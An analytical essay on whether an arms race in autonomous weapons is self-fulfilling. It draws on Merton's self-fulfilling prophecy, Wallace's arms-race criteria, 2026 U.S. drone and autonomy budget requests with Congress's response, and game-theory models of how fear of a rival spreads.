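# The arms-race dynamic in military AI and whether a race to develop autonomous weapons is self-fulfilling

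## What an arms race is and what would make one self-fulfilling

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments that pay for such weapons often justify the spending by predicting that rivals will have them soon and that a military without them will lose. Critics reply that this prediction helps to make itself true, because rivals see the spending and respond with their own. The argument has run for more than a decade, and in that time armed forces have made the weapons part of their ordinary organisation. In September 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*).

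### Autonomous weapons and military AI

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs autonomy in American weapon programmes, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets, and engaging means attacking. A weapon that a person watches and can call off still counts if it needs no further input to attack. The directive classes a homing missile that steers itself towards a target picked by a person as only semi-autonomous.

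The Israeli Harpy drone is an example. From the early 1990s it could find, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) counted it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The same article warned that governments, campaigners and academics define the term differently, and that no definition has international agreement. The American definition has been stable. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the only change from the 2012 directive to the current one was the removal of "human" before "operator", which the new text defines as a person. The definition may now change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty update, asking in particular about shortened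 testing (Gallego, 2026). No revised text seems to have come out by early December.

The argument depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. If the Harpy counts, then the forecast that some rival would have autonomous weapons came true decades ago, and recent talk of an AI race cannot have caused it. If the term covers only weapons that use modern AI to recognise their targets, the history is much shorter. One possible example is Russia's V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find and strike targets without an operator. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it was in use by February 2025.

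Military AI is a much wider category that covers any military use of artificial intelligence, from logistics to targeting. In October 2026, for instance, the Pentagon began a pilot programme that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive documents (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Two countries could compete hard over software like this without either building a weapon that chooses its own targets.

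### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is abnormally fast military growth in two or more states, caused by their rivalry with each other. The standard example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires that growth be well above the normal rate (over about 10 percent a year) and that it result from the military competition, not domestic forces. Two states that modernise their forces at the same time, each for its own reasons, are therefore not in an arms race.

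The security dilemma is a looser and more common situation, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. John Herz named it in 1950, and Robert Jervis wrote the best-known account in 1978. In Scharre's example from the First World War, Germany took up chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained a significant advantage. The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less safe is not always bad for a state, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter. It becomes a problem when the rival reacts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole 2018) describes how AI might create a new security dilemma.

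Both concepts can apply whether or not the original fear was mistaken. A state can be in a security dilemma with a neighbour that really was about to arm. Critics who call the race self-fulfilling are making a more specific claim, based on an idea from sociology.

### Merton's bank

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable about a bank run in 1932. The Last National Bank is flourishing when a crowd of factory workers arrives to withdraw their money, having heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. The rumour is false, but no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once. Each withdrawal brings the bank nearer to failure, the growing queue persuades more people to join it, and the bank collapses within two days.

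Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in ways that make it true. People can respond to predictions about themselves, whereas a prediction about Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. If a false prediction that a bank will fail leads to its ruin, the prophet can cite the ruin as proof of having been right from the start.

Merton also applied the idea to armaments. In his example, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each meets the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the stockpiles grow until the expectation of war "helps create the actuality". This is a weaker claim than saying that the expectation was the reason for the war, and much of the argument over autonomous weapons depends on that difference.

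People may act on a doubtful rumour because ignoring a true one can be much worse than acting on a false one, as Biggs (2011) explains in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a review of the evidence since Merton. A depositor who withdraws from a sound bank loses little, while one who stays with a failing bank may lose everything, so it is rational to withdraw before knowing whether the rumour is true. Biggs extends this reasoning to conflicts in which each side would rather attack unnecessarily than wait when the other side is about to attack, and game theorists have developed a formal version for states that fear each other's weapons.

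According to the same review, economic historians found that American banks that failed in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, already differed from the banks that survived. Runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent ones. So in many real cases the frightened depositors were probably right about their bank, even though the runs would have looked just like the one in Merton's parable. Similarly, when an arms build-up follows a forecast, the forecast can look self-fulfilling even if it was right about conditions that already existed.

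### Four steps and a test

For a forecast about autonomous weapons to fulfil itself, four things have to happen in order.

1. **Forecast.** Officials in one state come to believe that a rival will build autonomous weapons.
2. **Investment.** They spend money on such weapons because of that belief, and would have spent less without it.
3. **Observation.** The rival notices the investment, or at least notices the talk that surrounds it.
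4. **Response.** The rival builds because of what it noticed.

The chain can break at any link. The investment link is weak where officials had already decided to spend and use the forecast only to justify the decision. Biggs raises this doubt about Merton's main case, racial discrimination in the United States. Merton held that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed them less able. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear, and asks whether changing the belief alone would have changed the behaviour. For a defence budget, the equivalent question is whether the spending would stop if a reliable intelligence report showed that the rival had no programme.

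Autonomous weapons are harder to observe than battleships, because autonomy depends partly on software and orders. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that a human operator makes the final decision to attack. A foreign observer who saw only the aircraft could not tell which way its owner meant to use it. Published policy doesn't help much either, because even well-placed people misdescribe it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite an American rule requiring a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although no such rule exists.

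The rival's response, on the other hand, does not require it to accept the forecast or even know about it. In Biggs's example, police charge a crowd because they expect violence, and the crowd fights back because the charge has changed its options, whatever it thinks of the police's opinion. In the same way, a Chinese planner could respond to American drones without having read an American forecast about China.

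Whether a forecast is self-fulfilling depends on what the rival would have done without it. Imagine officials who predict that a rival will build autonomous drones, buy their own fleet because of that prediction, and find ten years later that the rival has 1,000. If the rival would otherwise have built none, the forecast was self-fulfilling. If it would have built 600 anyway, the forecast was self-reinforcing, because it added 400 drones to a build-up that had other causes. If it would have built all 1,000 anyway, the forecast was simply correct, no matter how much it changed spending at home. A forecast is also self-reinforcing if it leads a rival to build a weapon five years earlier than it otherwise would have.

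In a footnote, Merton also mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", a prophecy that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. A forecast of a rival's weapon might lead a government to invest so much that the rival gives up, or it might frighten both governments into a treaty.

Biggs counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if some of the people involved misread what happened and take the result as proof that the belief was true all along. This condition matters less for weapons. Officials often do reason this way about rivals, but a minister who started a new programme knowing that it would provoke neighbouring countries would cause the same race.

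No one can observe how events would have gone without the forecast, so the evidence has to be indirect. Archives sometimes show that a rival had no programme when the forecast began to circulate. Dates also help, because a project that started before the other side's investment became visible cannot have been a response to it. Records of the reasons officials gave each other in private are useful too, since these often differ from what they told the legislature.

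Two other explanations could account for the same build-up. One is that the weapon is useful whatever rivals do. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish its mission alone solves that problem even if the enemy has nothing similar. The V2U reportedly works where radio control is impossible. The other explanation is that the weapon benefits domestic groups, such as the companies that sell it, the military services that would operate it and politicians with factories in their districts. These groups have good reason to repeat a frightening forecast. If the forecast helps secure funding, it is a partial cause of the build-up, even if the people repeating it already wanted the weapon. Real programmes probably mix all of these motives, so it is easiest to conclude that a race is self-reinforcing and hardest to conclude that it is strictly self-fulfilling.

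### Where the claim comes from

The best-known early warning of an arms race in autonomous weapons is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI and robotics researchers released on 28 July at a major AI conference. Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales, led the effort. The signatories included Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the letter now has 34,378 signatures, according to its page. The researchers expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years and wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead with them, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

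In terms of the four steps, this claim is about observation and response. The trigger is a weapons programme, and the signatories did not discuss whether a forecast about rivals would start it. Part of their reasoning does not depend on rivalry, because cheap and useful things spread even without a race. They argued that the weapons require no costly or rare materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them and they would eventually reach terrorists and warlords.

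Paul Scharre, an autonomous weapons expert at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Killer Apps*, a 2019 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that the real danger to each country came from the perception of a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, and not from falling behind in AI. A country that believed its rivals were rushing could rush too, even if none of them was close to a breakthrough. He therefore urged officials to tone down their talk of an arms race, since it "could easily become self-fulfilling". Axios, in *Avoiding the AI weapons race* (2019), reported his warning using Merton's phrase, "self-fulfilling prophecy".

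In Scharre's version, the self-fulfilling part is mainly the haste. Militaries cut testing short because they think others are doing so, and this could happen even if no one built more weapons. The essay is about AI in general, with autonomous weapons as one case. It gives good support to the idea that talk of a race can make the competition more dangerous, but weaker support to the idea that such talk explains why a rival builds autonomous weapons in the first place.

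People who share these worries disagree about whether a race exists. Walsh told Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, that one was "happening amongst militaries around the world already". In the same article, Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, predicted that each side in a race would deny racing and blame the other. By 2021 Scharre had concluded that there was no AI arms race, chiefly because military spending on AI was too small. He called the competition a security dilemma instead, but still warned that merely believing in a race could lead militaries to field systems before they had finished testing them.

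## Does today's spending on autonomous weapons amount to an arms race?

Scharre concluded in 2021 that there was no AI arms race, based mainly on an estimate of American spending in fiscal 2020. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for more than ten times that amount for a single office that develops drones. The new figures weaken Scharre's reasoning, but they aren't enough to overturn the conclusion, because Congress had granted none of the increase by early December and outsiders can only guess at what China spends.

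### Wallace's criteria and the 2021 verdict

Wallace's definition covers more than fast growth caused by rivalry. As Scharre sets it out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, two states are in an arms race only if they meet four conditions:

1. Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
2. Their military capabilities are roughly comparable.
3. Military spending grows abnormally fast in both at the same time. The historical average is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race the rate is above 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent.
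4. The growth comes from the rivalry itself and not from domestic causes.

Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the first two conditions, but that military AI did not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI research in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a total of more than $700 billion. Private investment in AI was much larger, but most of it had nothing to do with weapons.

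This argument has a gap, because 0.7 percent is a share of the budget and Wallace's threshold is a rate of growth. The share matters if the test concerns total military spending, as Wallace's did, since doubling a $5 billion item in one year would have raised the whole American military budget by only 0.7 percent. But people also speak of arms races in one kind of weapon, such as battleships, and spending on a small category can grow very fast. A sensible test has to consider size as well as growth, because a programme that goes from $1 million to $2 million has grown by 100 percent but would not worry a rival.

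Scharre's denial was also narrower than the article's title suggests. Scharre acknowledged that scholars use different thresholds for an arms race, and that some use none. The article also included a looser meaning from biology, where predators and prey evolve in response to each other. In that sense, Scharre wrote, militaries could enter an "arms race in speed", each automating more of its decisions to keep pace with the other. Such a race might barely show in a budget, since software that shortens a decision from minutes to seconds may cost very little.

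In 2019 Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military AI, wrote that the term "arms race" "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre quotes this line and agrees with it, first because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Countries that adopt such technologies early gain military power. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. But it would be odd to call the building of textile mills an arms race. By 2026 Scharre was calling the contest an "adoption competition", which emphasizes how quickly armed forces adopt existing technology.

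This objection works well against the phrase "AI arms race" but less well against the idea of a race in autonomous weapons, because a drone that picks and attacks its own targets is plainly a weapon. The narrower idea is hard to check, though, because no government publishes a budget for autonomous weapons.

### What the Pentagon asked for

Official American figures for autonomy begin with the budget request for fiscal 2026, which started in October 2025. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reports that this was the first budget to give autonomy its own section, with a request of $13.4 billion. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* lists $9.4 billion for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems,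 which leaves a little over $1 billion for everything else. Remotely operated aircraft are flown by human pilots, so much of the $13.4 billion may have been for machines that no one would call autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 centred on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office it set up in 2025 to speed up the purchase of cheap drones. It asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG, about 240 times the $225.9 million the office received in fiscal 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains that $1 billion of this was in the regular budget and the rest was to come from a separate bill, which is why some reports give the figure as $53.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this looked like the largest one-year increase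 for any defence programme or office. The $75 billion in its headline also includes technology for shooting drones down.

The 24,070 percent figure is a poor measure of how fast American spending on autonomy would grow. DAWG's $225.9 million was less than 2 percent of the $13.4 billion requested for autonomy in the same year, so nearly all the money was going through other offices. The new request put much of that work under one heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts", including operations, training and maintenance as well as buying the machines.

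The starting figure of $225.9 million may also be too low, because it may leave out money from an earlier special bill. DAWG's director told a Senate committee in March that the group was already using that money (Marks, 2026, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*). Another possible starting point is the $500 million the Pentagon requested in fiscal 2025 for Replicator, a programme that DAWG absorbed. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) says the programme originally aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. The $54.6 billion is about 242 times DAWG's 2026 funding and about 109 times the Replicator request, but only about four times the $13.4 billion for all autonomous systems.

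The last of these comparisons is the fairest, and DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) also uses it, but it is still rough. The 2027 figure includes "contested logistics", the delivery of supplies under attack, which may not have been in the earlier total. It excludes the drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, which were in a separate $21 billion, and the navy's own requests of $580 million for undersea drones and $380 million for uncrewed surface vessels.

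The size of the increase also depends on how quickly the money is spent. The official who spoke to Task & Purpose said that DAWG could take up to five years to spend it, or could spend it in two. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion is $10.7 billion a year, which is less than the Pentagon requested for autonomy in 2026. Over two years, it is $26.8 billion a year, twice the 2026 request. The Pentagon planned to spend more heavily at the start, and ordinary weapons money can also take more than a year to spend, so the plan did include a real increase. I read the numbers as a doubling to a quadrupling, which is still far above Wallace's 10 percent.

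### What Congress granted

Nearly all of the money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Congress had used it in 2025 to provide about $152 billion for defence. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon wanted another $350 billion this way, including DAWG's $53.6 billion. The request was unlikely to pass from the start because of the midterm elections in November.

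By June senior senators doubted there would be a second such bill (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, responded that the department could give up some of its most expensive weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). In July Republicans had a framework for a bill, but Yaffee (2026, *Mike Rogers supports reconciliation package to fund the military*) put its defence and intelligence share at only $73 billion. DAWG's request alone would have used up almost three quarters of that. Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in October (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). A month later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going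 to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows that the House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee each backed the $1 billion that the Pentagon had requested for DAWG in the regular budget. Their bills did not address the other $53.6 billion, so they neither cut nor endorsed it. The Senate Armed Services Committee would also restrict DAWG's funds, along with Hegseth's travel money, until the Pentagon delivered reports it already owed to Congress.

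In November the Senate's appropriators offered more. *Defense, 2027*, a summary of their bill by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. That includes an additional $3 billion, spread across the armed services, for DAWG's work. If this comes on top of the $1 billion, the total is $4 billion, or about 18 times what DAWG received in 2026 and 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. For Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, the senators moved more than half of the reconciliation request into the regular budget ($9.4 billion of $17.5 billion), compared with about 6 percent for DAWG.

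The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to one-time money in general, not to drones in particular, on the grounds that manufacturers need steady orders. It adds that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the funds.

| Stage | Regular budget for DAWG | Reconciliation money for DAWG |
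|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million received | Some, amount unclear |
| Fiscal 2027 request, April 2026 | $1 billion | $53.6 billion |
| House and two committees, June and July | $1 billion | Outside their bills |
| Senate appropriators, November | An additional $3 billion | None |
| Enacted by early December | No new full-year money | None |

None of these bills had become law by early December. A stopgap law froze Pentagon spending levels until 11 December, as Hadley (2026) reported in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*. Negotiators failed to reach a deal over the weekend of 5 and 6 December, and Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that defence officials were hoping for a smaller increase to replace used munitions. A foreign government that read only the April headlines would have badly overestimated what the United States was about to spend.

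### What outsiders can know about China and Russia

Neither China nor Russia publishes a figure for spending on autonomy comparable to the American one. China announces a total defence budget with little detail, and Russia keeps much of its military spending secret. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used public purchasing records to estimate that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is useful as a rough minimum, since secret contracts would not appear in those records. But Wallace's test requires the rate at which spending is growing, which one estimate from one period cannot show.

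Total military budgets are easier to estimate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's spending in 2024 at $314 billion, up 7 percent after inflation, and Russia's at $149 billion, up 38 percent. China's growth was above Wallace's normal rate but below the arms-race threshold. Russia's was well above the threshold, but its large war in Ukraine is enough to explain the increase, without American drones as a cause.

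Even complete budgets would leave much out. Analysts can count ships and missile silos, but software that lets a drone attack by itself can be copied to another thousand drones at almost no cost, so a budget may not show how many drones have it. The same image-recognition program might sort office photographs or choose targets for a missile, and an accountant would have to decide which budget line it belongs to. Civilian companies also pay for much of the underlying research.

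Any test based on spending can also miss a race to build cheap weapons. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones were destroying radars worth millions. A country could build a dangerous drone force with little change to its total budget. Wallace's threshold suits battleships, which were so expensive that a race to build them was bound to show up in military spending.

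### How each criterion comes out

The United States and China still meet the condition of interdependence, and arguably the condition of comparable capabilities. Russia fits the second condition less well. It rivals the United States in nuclear weapons, but its total military spending in 2024 was less than a sixth of the American figure.

Whether spending is growing unusually fast depends on what one measures. For military AI in the broad sense, the United States clearly wants to spend a larger share than Scharre's 0.7 percent. Besides the money for DAWG, the 2027 request included $29.5 billion for the Artificial Intelligence Arsenal. Together they come to about $84 billion, or 5.8 percent of the $1.45 trillion that the Pentagon requested. The older percentage covers only research, while the newer one includes a great deal of hardware, but the difference is too large for definitions to explain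 all of it. The request would have easily put the United States past Wallace's growth threshold, but Congress had not approved it by early December. Without Chinese figures, no one can show that two countries are increasing their spending abnormally fast at the same time.

Total military spending follows a similar pattern. The full American request was 44 percent above the previous year's budget. The Senate bill totals nearly $1.1 trillion, compared with $1.01 trillion enacted for 2026. This implies growth of less than 10 percent even before adjusting for inflation, although the two totals do not cover exactly the same items.

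There is no spending series for autonomous weapons alone to test in any of the three countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* stated in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were "not yet in widespread development". If that is right, spending on them starts from a low base, and almost any serious programme would exceed 10 percent growth in its first years. The growth rate would look the same whether the programme was the beginning of an arms race or just the ordinary arrival of a new weapon.

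Budget figures cannot show what caused the growth. When officials presented the 2027 request, they cited drone warfare in Ukraine, which is a reason to buy drones whether or not China does. If the growth came mainly from such lessons, it would not meet Wallace's fourth condition, however large it became.

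## How fear of a rival's weapons can cause a race that neither side wants

Game theory can't show whether fear of a rival is behind a country's rising budget, but it can identify the conditions under which such fear would change a government's decision. Sometimes a government would make the same choice whatever it expected its rival to do. When the choice does depend on that expectation, two governments that would both prefer to live without a weapon can each build it because they fear the other will.

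### Two games

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, reduce the problem to a single decision that two states make at the same moment: build a new weapon or don't. Building costs c. A state that builds while its rival does not gains m from having the weapon alone. A state that goes without while its rival builds loses d. The four possible payoffs to a state are:

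| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| State builds | −c | m − c |
| State does not build | −d | 0 |

The cost c includes money, political trouble at home, moral objections and whatever else the government could have done with the resources. It is lower for a government that expects prestige from the weapon or would find it useful regardless of what its rivals had.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller than m and m is smaller than d. For example, if c = 4, m = 6 and d = 12, a state whose rival builds gets −4 by building and −12 by not building. A state whose rival does not build gets 2 by building and 0 by not building. Each state does better by building whatever its rival does, so even an intelligence report that cut the estimated chance of a rival programme from 90 percent to 10 percent would not change its decision. Both states therefore build and get −4,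 although both would have preferred the 0 they would have got if neither had built.

If c lies between m and d, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose c and d stay at 4 and 12, but m falls to 0.5. Building is still better for a state if its rival builds (−4 rather than −12), but it is now worse if the rival does not (−3.5 rather than 0). Each state therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer that neither builds.

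In a stag hunt the forecast decides the outcome. Let p be the probability that the rival will build. Building then yields (1 − p)m − c on average, because the state pays the cost for certain but gains m only if the rival refrains. Not building yields −pd. The two are equal when

p = (c − m) / (d − m).

This is the tipping belief. With c = 4, m = 0.5 and d = 12, it is 3.5/11.5, or about 30 percent. A government that puts the chance of a rival programme at 20 percent expects −3.6 from building and −2.4 from not building, so it refrains. At 40 percent it expects −3.7 from building and −4.8 from not building, so it builds. A new intelligence estimate that raises the chance from 20 to 40 percent therefore reverses the decision, even though the weapon and its price have not changed.

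The tipping belief is well below 50 percent because being caught without the weapon is much worse than building it needlessly. Merton's depositors faced the same imbalance when they heard a doubtful rumour about their bank. Because of this imbalance, forecasts about how decisive a weapon will be can matter as much as forecasts about who will build it. If analysts persuade the government that d is 24 rather than 12, the tipping belief falls to about 15 percent, and a government that still sees only a 20 percent chance of a rival programme will now build.

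### How fear spreads when costs are private

If both governments knew they were in a stag hunt, it would be hard to explain why they raced. Jervis, who used the stag hunt in his account of the security dilemma, thought that arms spirals happened partly because leaders did not understand them. Baliga and Sjöström show that leaders who understand the situation perfectly can still race if neither side knows the other's cost of arming.

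Their argument formalises an older one by Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 imagined an armed homeowner meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other will shoot out of the same fear.

Suppose that each government knows its own cost of building but has only a general idea of its rival's. Let F(c) be the share of possible rivals whose cost is c or less. Some, called dominant types, have costs below m and build whatever the other side does. The rest would refrain if they were sure that their rival would too.

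Let costs be spread evenly from 0 to 10, with m = 0.5 and d = 12. Only 5 percent of possible rivals are dominant types. But a state with a cost of 1 has to take that 5 percent seriously, since being caught without the weapon would cost it 12. Its tipping belief is 0.5/11.5, or about 4 percent, so it builds. In general, if a state expects every rival with a cost below x to build, it will build too as long as its own cost is below

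m + F(x)(d − m).

Putting in x = 0.5 gives 1.08, so every state with a cost below 1.08 builds out of fear of the dominant types. Each government can work this out about its rival, so it puts the chance that the rival will build at about 11 percent, and the cut-off rises to 1.74. Repeating the step gives 2.50, 3.37, 4.38, 5.53, 6.86 and 8.39. In the ninth round the cut-off passes 10, and every type builds.

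Game theorists call this a contagion, although it takes place entirely in the governments' reasoning, before anyone has built anything. Whether it reaches even the states with the highest costs depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, which is that F(c)d must be at least c for every possible c. A state with cost c that expects every rival with a lower cost to build faces a probability F(c) of losing d, so its expected loss from going without the weapon is F(c)d. If that is at least c, the state builds, and the same reasoning then applies to a state with a slightly higher cost. In the example, F(c)d is 1.2c, so the condition holds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no state could do better by changing only its own.

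Each government in this race correctly predicts that its rival will build. In 95 percent of cases the prediction is self-fulfilling by the counterfactual test, because the rival would have refrained if it had expected restraint. In the other 5 percent the prediction is correct but not self-fulfilling, because the rival is a dominant type, which would build whatever it expected.

If low-cost rivals are rarer, so that F(c) = (c/10)², the cut-off starts at 0.5, moves to 0.529 and stops near 0.53. About 0.3 percent of states build, nearly all of them dominant types. Fear hardly spreads because so few states have costs just above the cut-off. Only 1 percent of possible rivals have costs of 1 or less, compared with 10 percent under an even spread.

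The squared formula also makes dominant types rarer, at 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent, but that alone does not stop the race. If costs are spread evenly and m is only 0.025, dominant types also make up 0.25 percent of rivals, yet the contagion still reaches everyone, in 24 rounds instead of nine. Whether the race spreads depends on how common governments think *nearly* aggressive rivals are, meaning those that would build on a slight suspicion. Arguments about whether a rival government is bent on domination may therefore overlook this more important question.

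When the multiplier condition fails, restraint becomes possible but not certain. In the squared example, every type has a cost below 12, so every type would build if it were sure that its rival would. Universal building is therefore also an equilibrium. Which outcome occurs depends on whether each government initially puts the probability that the other will build above or below about 67 percent. If both start at 70 percent, 73 percent of types want to build, which raises the estimate until every type builds. If they start at 60 percent, only 55 percent want to build, and the estimate falls towards 0.3 percent. The model has only one round of decisions, so this step-by-step revision illustrates the result but is not part of the proof. Of all these cases, this one is the closest to Merton's bank, because the same two states can end up armed or unarmed depending on a shared expectation.

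Fear can also stop spreading when some states would not build even if they were certain that their rival would. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a formula for this case when costs are evenly spread. If costs run from 0 to 10, all states build. If they run up to 12.5, 4 percent of states have costs so high that they would never build, and the share that builds falls to half. If they run up to 15, a fifth would never build and only 14 percent build.

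The other is knowledge of a rival's cost. If one side's cost became public, both states could refrain, as long as that cost was high enough and the other side was not a dominant type. In the first example, the cost would have to be above 1.08, as it is for 89 percent of states. The race requires both sides to be substantially uncertain about each other's cost. If each government knew its rival's cost fairly precisely, and that cost was well above m, the multiplier condition would fail.

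### Cheap talk and provocation

Baliga and Sjöström also ask whether talking would help if neither side could be held to its word. One reason to doubt it is that every type of state, including those that plan to build, wants its rival not to build. All of them should therefore send the same reassuring message, which would carry no information.

Their answer is that states differ in how much they need to know. A dominant type builds regardless, so its rival's plans make no difference to its decision. A state with a fairly low cost is in a different position, because it badly wants to match whatever its rival does. It will risk sounding hostile if that gets it a clear answer. In the equilibrium they construct, the two sides send messages at the same time and then act as follows:

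- **High-cost states** send a friendly message, and refrain if they receive one in return.
- **The lowest-cost states**, including all the dominant types, also send a friendly message but build anyway.
- **States in between** send a hostile message. If both sides are hostile, each learns that the other is not a dominant type, and neither builds. If only one is hostile, both build.

The hostile messages separate the in-between states from the friendly group. Fear had spread through those states from the dominant types to everyone else, so separating them stops the contagion. A race was certain without talk, but with it the chance that either side builds falls towards zero as dominant types become rarer.

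Dominant types have to be very rare for mutual restraint to be likely, though. Solving the equations for the evenly spread example, with 5 percent dominant types, gives a 43 percent chance that neither side builds, a 30 percent chance that both do and a 27 percent chance that one builds alone. To raise the chance of mutual restraint to 89 percent, m has to fall to 0.005, which makes only one state in 2,000 a dominant type. Talk makes restraint possible, but it sometimes leaves one side deceived, and there is always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and race as before.

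Talk cannot prevent an arms race in a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides will build weapons no matter what they hear, so a promise to refrain is worthless and a friendly message gives neither side a reason to change course. The same problem arises in a stag hunt if many states would build whatever their rival did, because a peaceful state then has too much to lose by trusting a friendly message. Acharya and Ramsay, in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), reached more pessimistic results about communication in a related model. In their survey *Causes of War* (2024), Baliga and Sjöström reconcile these with the more optimistic results by noting that talk cannot bring peace if every state that merely wants security loses little by acting aggressively. Real arms negotiations can also include inspections and penalties, which these models leave out.

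Talk from a third party can do harm. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models a provocateur in country A who wants A to act aggressively and country B to hold back. The provocateur knows whether A's leader is inclined to act aggressively, but can only make a public statement. One of the paper's examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

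Both governments respond to the provocateur even though they know exactly what the provocateur wants. The provocateur speaks up only when A's leader is wavering, which means that the leader would refrain if left alone but would arm if B seemed likely to. B's leader hears the statement and expects A to arm, so B will probably arm as well. A's leader expects this and arms. Neither side can safely ignore the provocation while it expects the other to react. Silence also does damage, because the provocateur has no reason to speak when A's leader is already determined to arm, so B becomes more suspicious of A when the provocateur is silent. Every type of leader in both countries, even the most hawkish, would be better off without the provocateur.

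A public forecast of an arms race could have the same effect. A company that sells drones, or a commentator who wants more of them, might announce that a race with China is unavoidable. That would be enough if it led Chinese officials to conclude that Washington was now more likely to build the weapons. This extends the model, and it applies only if the speaker knows something about the U.S. government's leanings that foreigners do not.

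### What a build-up reveals

In the 2004 model, each state decides without seeing what the other has done. A race still happens, even though observation, one of the four steps from forecast to response, is missing. If expectations alone can start a race, the difficulty of observing autonomous weapons does not prevent one.

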